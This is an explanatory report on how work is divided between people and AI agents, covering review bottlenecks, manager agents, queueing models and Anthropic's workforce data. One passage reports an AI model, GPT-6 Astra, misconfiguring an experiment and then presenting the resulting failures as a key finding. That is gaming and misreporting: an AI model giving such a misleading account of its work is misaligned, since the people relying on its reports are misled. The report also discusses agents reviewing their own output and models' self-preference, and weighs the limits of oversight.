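Anthropic's expertise study examined how people and Claude Code divide decisions, using about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions are about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

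On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The agent took about eight actions per request when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when the agent did most of the planning as well as the execution.

People who understood the problem were more successful. Anthropic rated each user's expertise at the task, whatever their job. Its example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and notices the month-end case that the script gets wrong. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

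| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

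Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of task, estimated value, subject and month, and from similar occupations, which makes it less likely that experts merely chose easier work. The way the study measured expertise is a more serious problem. The classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, using the same transcript that was used to determine success, so a user whose session goes badly may look less expert. The study also could not observe whether anyone used the work afterwards. It would still be surprising if knowledge of the problem made no difference, since people make most of the planning decisions.

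### What developers say about the new role

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) analyses 331 answers from August 2026 in which developers at Microsoft described what AI lets them do at work that they could not do before. Most described doing familiar work faster (45%) or taking on work that had been out of reach (36.9%). Only 12.4% were mainly about a new kind of work: directing agents, setting standards for them and building what they need. Because the question was about new abilities, the 12.4% does not measure how many developers direct agents.

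Those who did describe the role wrote about coordinating streams of work and judging the results. One said that AI writes more than 90% of the team's code and that the developers act "as a manager of agents". Several had trouble telling when a task was finished. One complained that "Right now AI sort of just stops", and others wrote tests and exit criteria, the conditions work must meet to count as done. One expected most of engineering to become refining those criteria.

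*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team might organise this work around written specifications. One of its examples is a feature that refunds customers.

1. A developer writes the specification. It requires that a refund happen exactly once, however many times the same request arrives.
2. The developer gives it to three agents, each working in a separate copy of the code. The order of the work, the number of agents and the freedom each one has are all the developer's decisions.
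3. An agent finds that the specification does not settle how to divide a long list of refunds into pages. It presents two options and waits. An engineer answers in one line, and the team adds the answer to the specification.
4. A reviewer compares the three versions with the specification and rejects one that could pay twice if two requests arrived together. With a vague instruction to "add refunds", all three would have looked equally plausible.
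5. When a senior engineer has corrected the same fault three times, the team turns the correction into a standing rule that every agent receives.

Díaz and colleagues call these activities briefing, orchestration, consultation, review and norm encoding. They based their account mainly on practitioners' reports, talks and early research papers, and present it as a first step that still needs testing. It does show how much writing the new role involves. The developer writes almost none of the refund code but is responsible for the requirement that distinguishes a correct version from a faulty one.

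They also recommend that a team decide in writing how much autonomy each kind of task allows, as Dayos does with its IT requests. But Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, so an agent's freedom may depend mostly on who is using it. Most of their respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. To grant more autonomy, respondents wanted reliability, and in more than half of the responses they also asked for limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions or a way to undo them.

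Choudhuri and colleagues warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. Their survey did not test whether this is happening. In 2025, some of Anthropic's engineers similarly worried that relying on the agent would erode the coding skills they need to supervise it.

### How far this applies outside programming

Nearly half of the actions Anthropic recorded among its customers' agents were in software, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude Code sessions are also overwhelmingly about software. Codex users outside OpenAI use it mainly for software too, though growth has been faster among non-developers.

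Microsoft, which sells coding agents, describes four roles for people: author, editor, director and orchestrator. An author does the work with suggestions from AI, an editor revises AI drafts, a director hands over whole tasks, and an orchestrator runs several agents on a shared list of work. Microsoft argues that developers were the first to become directors and orchestrators because code either passes its tests or fails them, so agents can check their own work. People in law, finance or marketing would have to define good work and find a way to measure it before they could delegate as much.

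This seems right for part of office work. An agent can check whether an invoice matches an order almost as mechanically as it tests code. But it has no similar test for whether the budget holder agreed to a higher price by phone, or whether a dispute letter will offend a supplier the council depends on.

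## Which review and follow-up tasks are agents taking over?

Agents now do much of the first pass in code review, customer service and data labelling, where they comment on code, answer customers and propose labels. People handle part of the remaining work, and some of it never reaches a person. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in code review, because open-source projects keep public records of who commented on what.

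### Code review

Developers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, a set of edits that others can read and discuss before someone merges them into the main version. A review agent reads the edits, comments on possible faults and often suggests replacement code. The developer can adopt the suggestion, ignore it or tell an agent to fix the problem.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They found that 61% had no recorded review. Of the reviewed pull requests, 59% were reviewed by agents alone, 10% by people alone, and 31% by both. People therefore reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

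Human work gets similar treatment, so this does not seem to be neglect of agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests within projects that had both.

| Who left a review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
| Agents only | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |

In these projects, people reviewed about three in ten pull requests, whether a person or an agent had written them. About 26% of human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. It is hard to tell how closely people read the code, because the study groups all other human comments together, from detailed criticism to remarks like "thanks". Some developers may also have read an agent's code before it became a pull request, which would leave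 no review on record.

Agents' comments are narrower than people's, and developers act on them less often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects that use review agents heavily. More than 95% of the agents' comments pointed out defects or ways to improve the code. People also asked why the code's author had chosen a design, requested tests and explained the project's conventions. Of the conversations that agents started, at least 85% ended after the first comment.

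Developers adopted 16.6% of the agents' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. An ignored suggestion may be correct but too minor to bother with, and a human reviewer who has to type each comment probably leaves those out. But a developer has to read a suggestion to reject it, so part of the reviewer's work has moved to the person who receives the review. The data end in November 2025, and better agents may have narrowed the gap since then.

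Agents also do some of the follow-up. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which software turned up to 31% of reviewers' written comments into working code changes. But Zhong and colleagues found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing agent-written code than when reviewing human-written code.

Studies differ on whether projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists several that found they do, and another in which projects accepted those from Claude and Codex more often. It also notes that Codex opened over 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, which explains why developers worry about pull requests queuing for human review.

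### Customer service

A customer-service agent reads a message, looks up the account, and either resolves the issue or passes it to a person. Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, has published figures about its agent since 2024, and the company's position has changed since then.

Klarna's AI assistant, built with OpenAI, handled 2.3 million customer chats in 35 languages in one month and did the work of 700 employees, according to Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts this at about two-thirds of all chats, which would leave more than a million a month for people. If 700 employees had shared the 2.3 million chats, each would have handled around 150 per working day, or about one every three minutes. Many of the chats must have been short and simple, unless staff usually handle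 several at once.

By December 2024, Klarna had stopped hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results to prove that AI could eventually replace all jobs.

In 2025 he took a more moderate line. Sacra reports that he said in the middle of the year that people would provide VIP service while AI answered the easy questions. Klarna also began recruiting support staff from its own customers, who already know the product and can log in when demand rises. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) describes a return to human customer service.

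However, the agent's share of the work did not shrink. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. Sacra gives a similar figure, more than 850, for early 2026. Klarna seems to have brought people back for certain customers and difficult cases while keeping the agent on routine ones.

Klarna reported these numbers, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public for part of this period. "The work of 853 staff" is an estimate of how many people the company would otherwise have needed, so it depends on how long Klarna assumes each chat would take them. Computer Weekly reports that Klarna's workforce across the whole company, not just customer service, fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 over three years as AI took on the work of people who left.

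Much less is known about what happens after an agent closes a case. Sumability reports that Klarna's assistant had 25% fewer repeat inquiries than human staff, but this count misses customers who still have a problem and don't write again. For example, a customer whose promised refund is late may give up or complain to the shop instead. The comparison also favours the agent if human staff get the harder cases, which are more likely to need a second conversation. Randomly assigning similar cases to the agent or to staff would give a fairer result.

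An agent that can read the payment records could also check on the sixth day and write to the customer first. Fewer repeat inquiries would then mean the agent was following up properly.

### Data labelling

Data labelling means attaching a category or score to each item in a collection, so that researchers can count the items or developers can train a model on them. Without a model, someone has to read every item, but when a model assigns the labels, a person can define the categories and check a sample. Zhong and colleagues used this method in their study because they could not read all 278,790 review conversations themselves.

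1. They took nine types of feedback from an earlier study and wrote a description of each into a prompt.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each conversation to a type and rated its own confidence from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers dropped every conversation with a rating below 8, which was 3.6% of them, or about 10,000.
4. One of the researchers labelled 383 comments by hand and compared the results with the model's.

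They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for labels that match by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zhong and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.85, which researchers usually consider very good. Two labellers would get this kappa if they agreed on 91% of comments when chance alone would produce 40% agreement, since (0.91 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.85.

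The person read about one comment in every 730. That sample is enough to support a broad finding, such as that agents comment mainly on defects and improvements, but it is a weak check on rare categories. A type of feedback that makes up 1% of comments would appear only about four times in it. The model's confidence also doesn't guarantee that its label is correct. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which another model, GPT-4o, agreed with people about 81% of the time even on labels where its confidence was high.

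The 10,000 conversations with low ratings were not sent to anyone. A researcher can leave such cases out of a comparison, but a company that sorts complaints by urgency would have to send them to a person as exceptions.

Duma and colleagues checked the existing labels in a public dataset and found that some pull requests marked as human-written had been created by software. They searched for account names containing "[bot]" and for text that mentioned AI tools, inspected every match by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests from the human group. An agent-written pull request without any of these signs would have stayed in that group, because the researchers inspected only the matches.

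### What gets past an agent and a person

The same weakness affects any two-stage review in which an agent checks everything and a person reads only what the agent flags. The following invented figures show how this arrangement can succeed or fail.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 outputs, 100 are faulty. An agent reviewer flags 80 of the faulty outputs and 45 sound ones, so a person reads 125. The person catches 72 of the 80 flagged faults, or 90%. The agent misses 20 faults and the person misses 8, so 28 get through. A tired person who reads all 1,000 outputs and catches 70% of the faults lets 30 through, so the two-stage review does slightly better with an eighth of the human reading.

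If an agent flags a share *a* of the faults and a person catches a share *h* of those, the share of all faults that gets through is 1 − *a* × *h*. Here that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The person cannot make up for a low *a*, because they see only the faults the agent flags. If the agent flagged fewer than 78 of the 100 faults, the tired person working alone would catch more.

The result also depends on the person being more accurate when they have less to check. If they still caught only 70% of the flagged faults, 44 would get through. An alert person who read everything and caught 90% would miss only 10. The agent reviewer leaves people less to check, but whether that improves the result depends on how accurately they check.

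So far the example assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to notice any fault, which may not be true if the reviewer uses the same model that wrote the output. Suppose a client's financial year starts in April, so its third quarter runs from October to December. An agent takes "Q3" to mean July to September and writes a report on the wrong months. A reviewer built on the same model may make the same assumption, compare every figure with its source and find nothing wrong.

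If 50 of the 100 faults are of this kind and the reviewer flags only 10 of them, it still flags 40 of the other 50, along with the 45 sound outputs.

| Arrangement | Outputs the person reads | Faults the person catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired person reads everything | 1,000 | 70 | 30 |
| Agent reviewer, then a person | 125 | 72 | 28 |
| The same, with shared blind spots | 95 | 45 | 55 |

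Almost twice as many faults get through, while the person has less to read. A manager who looked only at the number of flags might think the work had improved.

To notice the problem, someone has to read some of the outputs the agent did not flag. In a random sample of 300 of these, a careful reader would find about 7 faults in the first case and 17 in the second. Dayos's fortnightly audit of the IT requests its agent settles alone can do this. Reading 300 extra outputs from every 1,000 would use up much of the time saved, but an organisation with steady work could spread the sample over several batches.

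There is some evidence that models judge their own work too leniently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of models from the same family, even after researchers controlled for quality. The models may only be favouring a familiar style, but a reviewer with that preference could still miss faults.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models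 could do. A reviewer built on the same model might miss this error. Checking the report against the data would not reveal it, because the numbers matched, so someone had to ask whether the experiment made sense.

Using a reviewer from a different model family is a sensible precaution, though models from different developers may still share some faults. Few of the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied seem to have done this. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed code submitted by an agent, it was reviewing its own work. The true amount of self-review could be quite different, because the sample was small and the study counted code as human-written if a person had submitted it.

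### Agents that assign work to people

In the cases so far, a person or a fixed procedure decides who does what. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose giving that job to a manager agent. A person states a goal, such as an updated quarterly report for a client. The manager agent divides it into tasks, works out which depend on others and assigns each to a person or another agent. It then monitors progress and changes the plan when something goes wrong. For example, if a section of the report fails its check, the manager agent stops the work that depends on that section and decides how to repair it. The person who set the goal oversees the process without approving each assignment.

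Masters and colleagues, who work at the London company DeepFlow, describe this mathematically as a partially observable stochastic game. Several players act in a changing situation, and each sees only part of it and has its own objectives. The situation at any time is

s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩

where G is the network of tasks and their dependencies, W the available workers, C their messages, X the documents and other products so far, and U how much the client or boss cares about cost, speed and quality. The manager agent sees the tasks and messages but may have to guess U, which can change halfway through. Workers may also put their own tasks ahead of the overall goal, as human employees sometimes do.

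To test the idea, the researchers built a simulator with 20 workflows, including contract negotiations and marketing campaigns, and used GPT-5 as the manager. They ran each workflow five times with each of three methods. In the first, the manager's next type of action was chosen at random. In the second, GPT-5 reasoned about what to do at every step. In the third, it assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone.

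| Method | Goals achieved | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning at every step | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The agent that managed continuously achieved less than the one that assigned all the tasks at once and stopped, and it was slower in 16 of the 20 workflows. Its workflows took 46.9 hours on average, partly because later tasks had to wait for people to finish earlier ones. Masters and colleagues concluded that intervention by a manager "can sometimes be actively detrimental". However, the agent that assigned everything at once broke more rules. Continuous management had a clearer benefit in work with many documents and audits, where it followed the rules better (0.58 against 0.42).

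GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. The simulated human workers are a more lasting limitation, because they cannot show how real employees would react to taking assignments from software.

Masters and colleagues discuss three objections on employees' behalf. The first is that people may be blamed for failures they could not control. If the manager agent gives a clerk an impossible deadline, the organisation may see only that the clerk missed it. They answer that the agent's messages and actions can be kept in a permanent record that would show who controlled what. This would help the clerk only if the clerk could see the record and challenge the organisation's conclusion.

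A manager agent could also learn from past data to give the interesting work to other agents or to one group of employees, and the tedious work to everyone else. Masters and colleagues propose to build fairness into the agent's objectives. One test they mention is envy-freeness, meaning that no worker would prefer someone else's tasks to their own. They add that it can be worth giving people work an agent could do, to help them learn or keep their skills.

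The third objection is surveillance, since an agent that monitors progress may read employees' messages and documents. Masters and colleagues suggest techniques that report team totals without exposing individuals. That could work for a monthly productivity report, but it is harder to reconcile with the manager agent's main job, because the agent cannot reassign a late task without identifying who is responsible for it. Their simulator did not measure fairness or privacy, so none of these answers has been tested.

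### People as tools that an agent can call

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, propose a more limited reversal, in which an agent leads the work and calls on a person for particular things. Tang and colleagues describe people to the agent much as an MCP server describes its tools, under three headings:

- capabilities, such as judgement, creativity or being able to do something in the physical world
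- information, such as specialist knowledge, private facts and personal preferences
- authority, meaning which decisions need the person's approval and what the agent may share.

The agent breaks a task into parts and calls the person when a part needs an ability, knowledge or approval listed in that person's description. In the council's invoice dispute, the clerk's description might list being able to telephone the budget holder, knowing the supplier's history and having to approve any price above the order. When the supplier claims that someone agreed to £2,300 by telephone, the agent asks the clerk to check, then uses the answer to continue. The clerk does not have to follow the case or decide what happens next.

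Tang and colleagues tested the design with 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned trips within a budget and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with an agent that led and called on them, and one with an ordinary assistant they had to direct. Both used GPT-4o, and the order varied.

| Result | Person directs | Agent leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plan, accuracy score | 72.7 | 86.7 |
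| Story outline, score from an AI grader | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| Story outline, win rate with human raters | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Mental effort in story writing | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but by too little to rule out chance. Participants said they had more to manage with the ordinary assistant because they had to keep writing prompts and checking the answers. They also credited the agent's step-by-step guidance, so some of the improvement may come from asking people better questions, whether the person or the agent leads.

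Tang and colleagues call people tools, which could draw the objection that their design takes away people's consent and authority. They reply that "tool" describes how the software coordinates the work, "not a reduction of human authority or responsibility". They expect people to refuse, negotiate and take their time, and they want each description to limit what the agent may ask. They also argue that people have more influence when an agent consults them on the decisions that matter than when they supervise everything. The experiment gives this some support, since participants reported that the agent was clearer about responsibility and permissions than the ordinary assistant. But some felt "carried along" by its guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints where the person can take control.

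The participants had an advantage many employees would lack, because they filled in their own descriptions the day before and the agent was helping them with their own trip or story. The council's clerk would be answering an agent that works for the council, perhaps under a description a manager wrote, and might not feel free to refuse its requests.

The limits on authority are also weaker than they sound. In Tang and colleagues' system, the description is part of the prompt, so the model has to interpret and follow it correctly. A council that wanted a guarantee would need its accounts system to block any payment at a higher price until the clerk had approved it.

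## How far does human attention limit what agents deliver?

If the council's accounts system blocks every higher payment until the clerk approves it, suppliers wait for the clerk, however fast the agents are. A few quantities that the council could measure determine how long suppliers wait and how many agents the clerk can keep up with. Some simple models with invented numbers show how.

### A queue in front of one reviewer

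Suppose agents deliver λ items an hour to a reviewer who can handle μ items an hour and takes them in order. In the standard model, the gaps between arrivals and the review times both vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. An item's average time from arrival to the end of its review is then

mean time in hours = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each item can handle six an hour. When three items arrive per hour, each takes an average of 20 minutes, including 10 minutes of waiting. When five arrive, the average rises to 60 minutes, including 50 minutes of waiting, even though the reviewer is free for ten minutes of each hour. At five and a half arrivals per hour, the average is two hours, and at six or more the backlog keeps growing.

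Items wait because they arrive at irregular intervals and reviews vary in length. If an item arrived exactly every 12 minutes and each review took exactly ten, nothing would wait. Agents' output may be more uneven than the model's arrivals, because agents that run overnight leave a whole night's work to be reviewed at nine in the morning. If a manager tries to fill the reviewer's ten free minutes an hour with more reviews, everyone will wait much longer.

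An agent that reviews items first can shorten the queue. If it settles two of the five items that arrive each hour, the average time an item spends waiting and being reviewed falls from 60 minutes to 20. But suppose those two were easy and would have taken the reviewer only two and a half minutes each. The other three take 15 minutes each, so the reviewer can handle only four an hour, and the average time is back to 60 minutes.

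The reviewer could also work faster. Cutting each review from ten minutes to seven and a half reduces the average delay from 60 minutes to 20, even with all five items still arriving. Because spending a quarter less time on each item removes two-thirds of the delay, a busy reviewer has a strong reason to skim.

### How many agents one person can run

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work at the same time. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers wanted to know how many robots one operator could control. The usual estimate is

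fan-out = time an agent runs unattended / attention it then needs + 1

If an agent runs for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's attention, that person can attend to nine other agents while it runs, so the fan-out is ten. If each result needs 15 minutes of review, the fan-out drops to four.

A faster agent lowers the fan-out. If the agent does the same task in 20 minutes, one person can keep only five agents at work, but still completes 12 five-minute checks an hour. The person gets more done only if each task needs less attention, or if the agent does more for the same attention. The number of agents people run at once, which OpenAI's researchers counted among Codex users, is therefore a poor guide to how much those people get done.

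The estimate is also an upper limit, because it holds only if the agents finish one after another. If running and checking times vary at random, as in the queue, several of the ten agents will sometimes finish together and at other times none will. Each agent then waits about ten minutes per round, and the person has nothing to do for about a sixth of the time, so together they complete ten rounds an hour instead of 12.

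Switching between agents takes attention too. If the person needs three minutes before each five-minute check to remember what the agent was doing, the fan-out falls from ten to six.

### When people see only exceptions

The economist Luis Garicano (2000) described a firm as a hierarchy of knowledge, in which workers solve the routine problems and pass the rest to people who know more. If agents take the workers' place, the number of tasks that one hour of human time can support is

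tasks per human hour = 1 / (*h* × share passed on)

where *h* is the hours a person spends on each exception. If each takes a quarter of an hour and agents pass on 10% of tasks, one human hour supports 40 tasks. A clerk with six hours a day for exceptions could support 240 invoices and would see 24 of them.

Halving the share of tasks passed to the clerk would double the number that an hour of the clerk's time supports, from 40 to 80, if the remaining exceptions took no longer on average. But a better agent probably learns to settle the easier exceptions first. If those that remain take twice as long, an hour still supports only 40 tasks. The clerk would then handle 12 difficult cases a day instead of 24 mixed ones, and the council would save no staff time.

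The gain shrinks further if people audit the cases that agents settle alone, to find exceptions the agents missed. Suppose a person spends ten minutes checking one task in every 20, which adds an average of half a minute per task. One human hour then supports 30 tasks instead of 40. Halving the share of exceptions raises this to 48, compared with 80 without the audits.

Economists have started to add AI to Garicano's hierarchy. Ide and Talamàs (2025) treat it as an independent problem solver and study how it changes the number of people one manager can support. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models AI that replaces the experts and answers workers' questions. In this model, the firm does best by hiring front-line workers who know less, because they can get answers from the AI. The best level of worker knowledge does not depend on the range of problems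 the AI can solve.

The kind of staff an organisation needs therefore depends on whether AI does the work or advises the people doing it. If the council's agents process the invoices, it needs clerks who can settle the hard cases. It may hire less knowledgeable clerks if they process the invoices themselves and ask an AI when they are stuck, but those clerks may be less able to tell when the AI is wrong.

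### Checking a chain of steps once

An organisation can also save attention by checking less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, using a model where a job is a fixed sequence of steps. Two of the five economists work at Microsoft, which sells AI agents.

In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The data scientist could do the first and last steps and give the middle three to an AI as a chain. The AI would pass its results from one step to the next, and the data scientist would check only the report. A longer chain would still need only one check, but each added step is another chance for it to fail.

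This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to check the AI's work and catches every failure, and the AI then redoes any failed work for another check. The table gives the average human time for the three middle steps.

| Chance that the AI gets a step right | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
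| 60% | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |

The single check becomes the better choice when the AI gets each step right more than about 58% of the time. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a better model may change little until it crosses a threshold like this, and that a firm would then reorganise several steps at once.

Chaining can also make it worth giving an AI a step that a person does better. Suppose the AI gets the first and third steps right 90% of the time but the second only 70%, and a person could do the second in three minutes. Considered alone, the second step should go to the person, because checking the AI's attempts would take 14 minutes on average. But if the person does it, the first step needs its own check, and the whole sequence takes 25 minutes of human time, compared with 18 if the AI does all three steps.

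These savings depend on Demirer and colleagues' questionable assumption that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it. The financial analyst with two versions of the third-quarter revenue could not have found the mistake by reading the finished slide. If a proper check had to go back through all three steps and took 30 minutes, chaining at 90% reliability would take 41 minutes, more than the 33 for separate checks.

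Demirer and colleagues also compared the model with data on which steps people already use AI for. They took the order of the steps from documented business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. As chaining predicts, steps done with AI came in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce, and among similar steps, those next to steps done with AI were more likely to involve AI themselves. But the same pattern could arise because neighbouring steps use the same software or are done by the same employee, who may be keen on AI. The pattern also does not show how often people checked the work.

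### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic, which sells agents and uses them heavily, has published the most detailed figures on attention inside one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used personnel records, agent logs, calendars and staff surveys. It found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) put the ratio in the research departments at 19 to one.

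The ratio depends on how the researchers counted. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the full report, explains that they added up the hours of all agents, including those started by other agents, so three agents working at the same time for an hour count as three hours. They assumed that staff worked 40 hours a week. If staff worked 60, the ratio would be four to one. They left out waits of more than 30 minutes, but apparently not shorter ones, so some of the six hours may have been idle.

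Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck and estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results for four groups of departments.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
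| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The researchers converted the agents' output into words and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. At that speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words per person per week. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would get through about 2% of their agents' output, and a lawyer would get through 38% of theirs in the same time.

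These hours are only a rough estimate of the necessary work, because nobody has to read everything an agent writes, and checking a contract or a program takes longer than reading it at an ordinary pace. Even so, there are too many hours for engineers to supervise these agents by reading all their output, so engineers have to choose what to read or get software to choose for them.

Another widely reported figure is that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the time in employees' sessions with Claude, or 80% of the delays, depending on the account. PyTorchKR and Dominguez describe it as the share of session time that the agent spent waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, also calls it a share of elapsed time, but the short description published with the article calls it a share of delays. If delays made up a tenth of a session,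 80% of them would be 8% of the session. Hochstein, who discusses the report in detail, writes that agents spent more time waiting for people than working, so the figure is probably a share of session time.

On that reading, someone with five sessions open would have an average of one agent working at any moment. This could be because people had started more agents than they could attend to, or because leaving a session open has no downside for them. An employee who starts an agent, goes to a 25-minute meeting and reads the result afterwards may add 20 minutes of waiting without delaying anyone.

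### Work on the agents, and more meetings

Employees responded to the large volume of output partly by building tools to manage it. Meta-work, such as instructing and monitoring agents, rose from 10% of their interactive sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. It was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. The estimates come from software that classified a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries. They are shares of sessions, not of working time.

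One employee had an agent sort the requests that came from other agents. Another gave a team of agents a performance review. The number of standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, according to Dominguez. The instructions may save employees from repeating many explanations, but someone has to keep them up to date.

Sorting the requests matters because agents are bad at signalling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with the same alarm whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein relates this to a paper by Klein, Woods and colleagues on what automation needs to be a good "team player", including some idea of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without that understanding, an agent can't tell when an interruption is worth it. A person who takes the requests in order may then handle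 several trivial ones before reaching an urgent one.

The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that trust and accountability between people still matter and that staff find meeting face to face essential. But Anthropic tripled in size over the same year, and people in larger companies have more colleagues to coordinate with. Hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster than technical hiring, which may also have raised the median. Meetings rose by 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody, so the change in the mix of jobs does not explain the whole increase, though the company's growth still could.

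Some jobs changed completely. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a product design team that used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026 AI took over the writing, and the team moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

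### Are busy agents useful?

Hochstein objects that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company pays employees by the month even when they are idle, but most of an agent's cost comes from running it. An agent waiting for a person therefore costs little unless someone needs the result, so the 80% figure alone is not evidence of a loss.

The report contains some evidence that people with agents produced more. Engineers saved 5.1 times as many changes to the company's code as in December 2025. Legal staff handled 3.1 times as many contracts, salespeople closed 1.7 times as many deals, and recruiters made 1.4 times as many hires. Demand for Anthropic's products was growing rapidly in the same months, which would have raised sales even without agents.

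The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, to isolate the effect of the tools. They tracked each person monthly and controlled for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone. Output rose after adoption. Engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than handwritten code from the same month and the same part of the program.

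This is better evidence than the raw totals, but the comparison was not an experiment. An engineer may start using an agent just as a large project begins, and would then have written more code anyway. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the researchers' warnings that "tool adoption is not random" and that more code need not mean better code or more benefit to the business. The quality measure also has a weakness, because someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change. If nobody has time to read most of the code, a low rate of reversals may partly reflect how little people check.

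Hochstein's objection therefore still partly holds. The figures support the claim that human attention limits how much Anthropic's agents produce, but they don't establish that the extra output would be worth having. A direct test would be to give some teams an extra reviewer and compare how soon they and other teams deliver something customers use.

### Fewer juniors among the technical hires

The share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in mid-2026. Among all its technical staff, it fell from 21% to 14%. Outside the technical departments, juniors continued to make up about a quarter of new hires.

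The number of junior technical employees probably still rose. Total staff tripled in a year, and the technical share fell only from 61% to 56%. On those figures, if juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff, there would still be over 80% more of them than before. But the number of juniors hired would have fallen unless total technical hiring had tripled.

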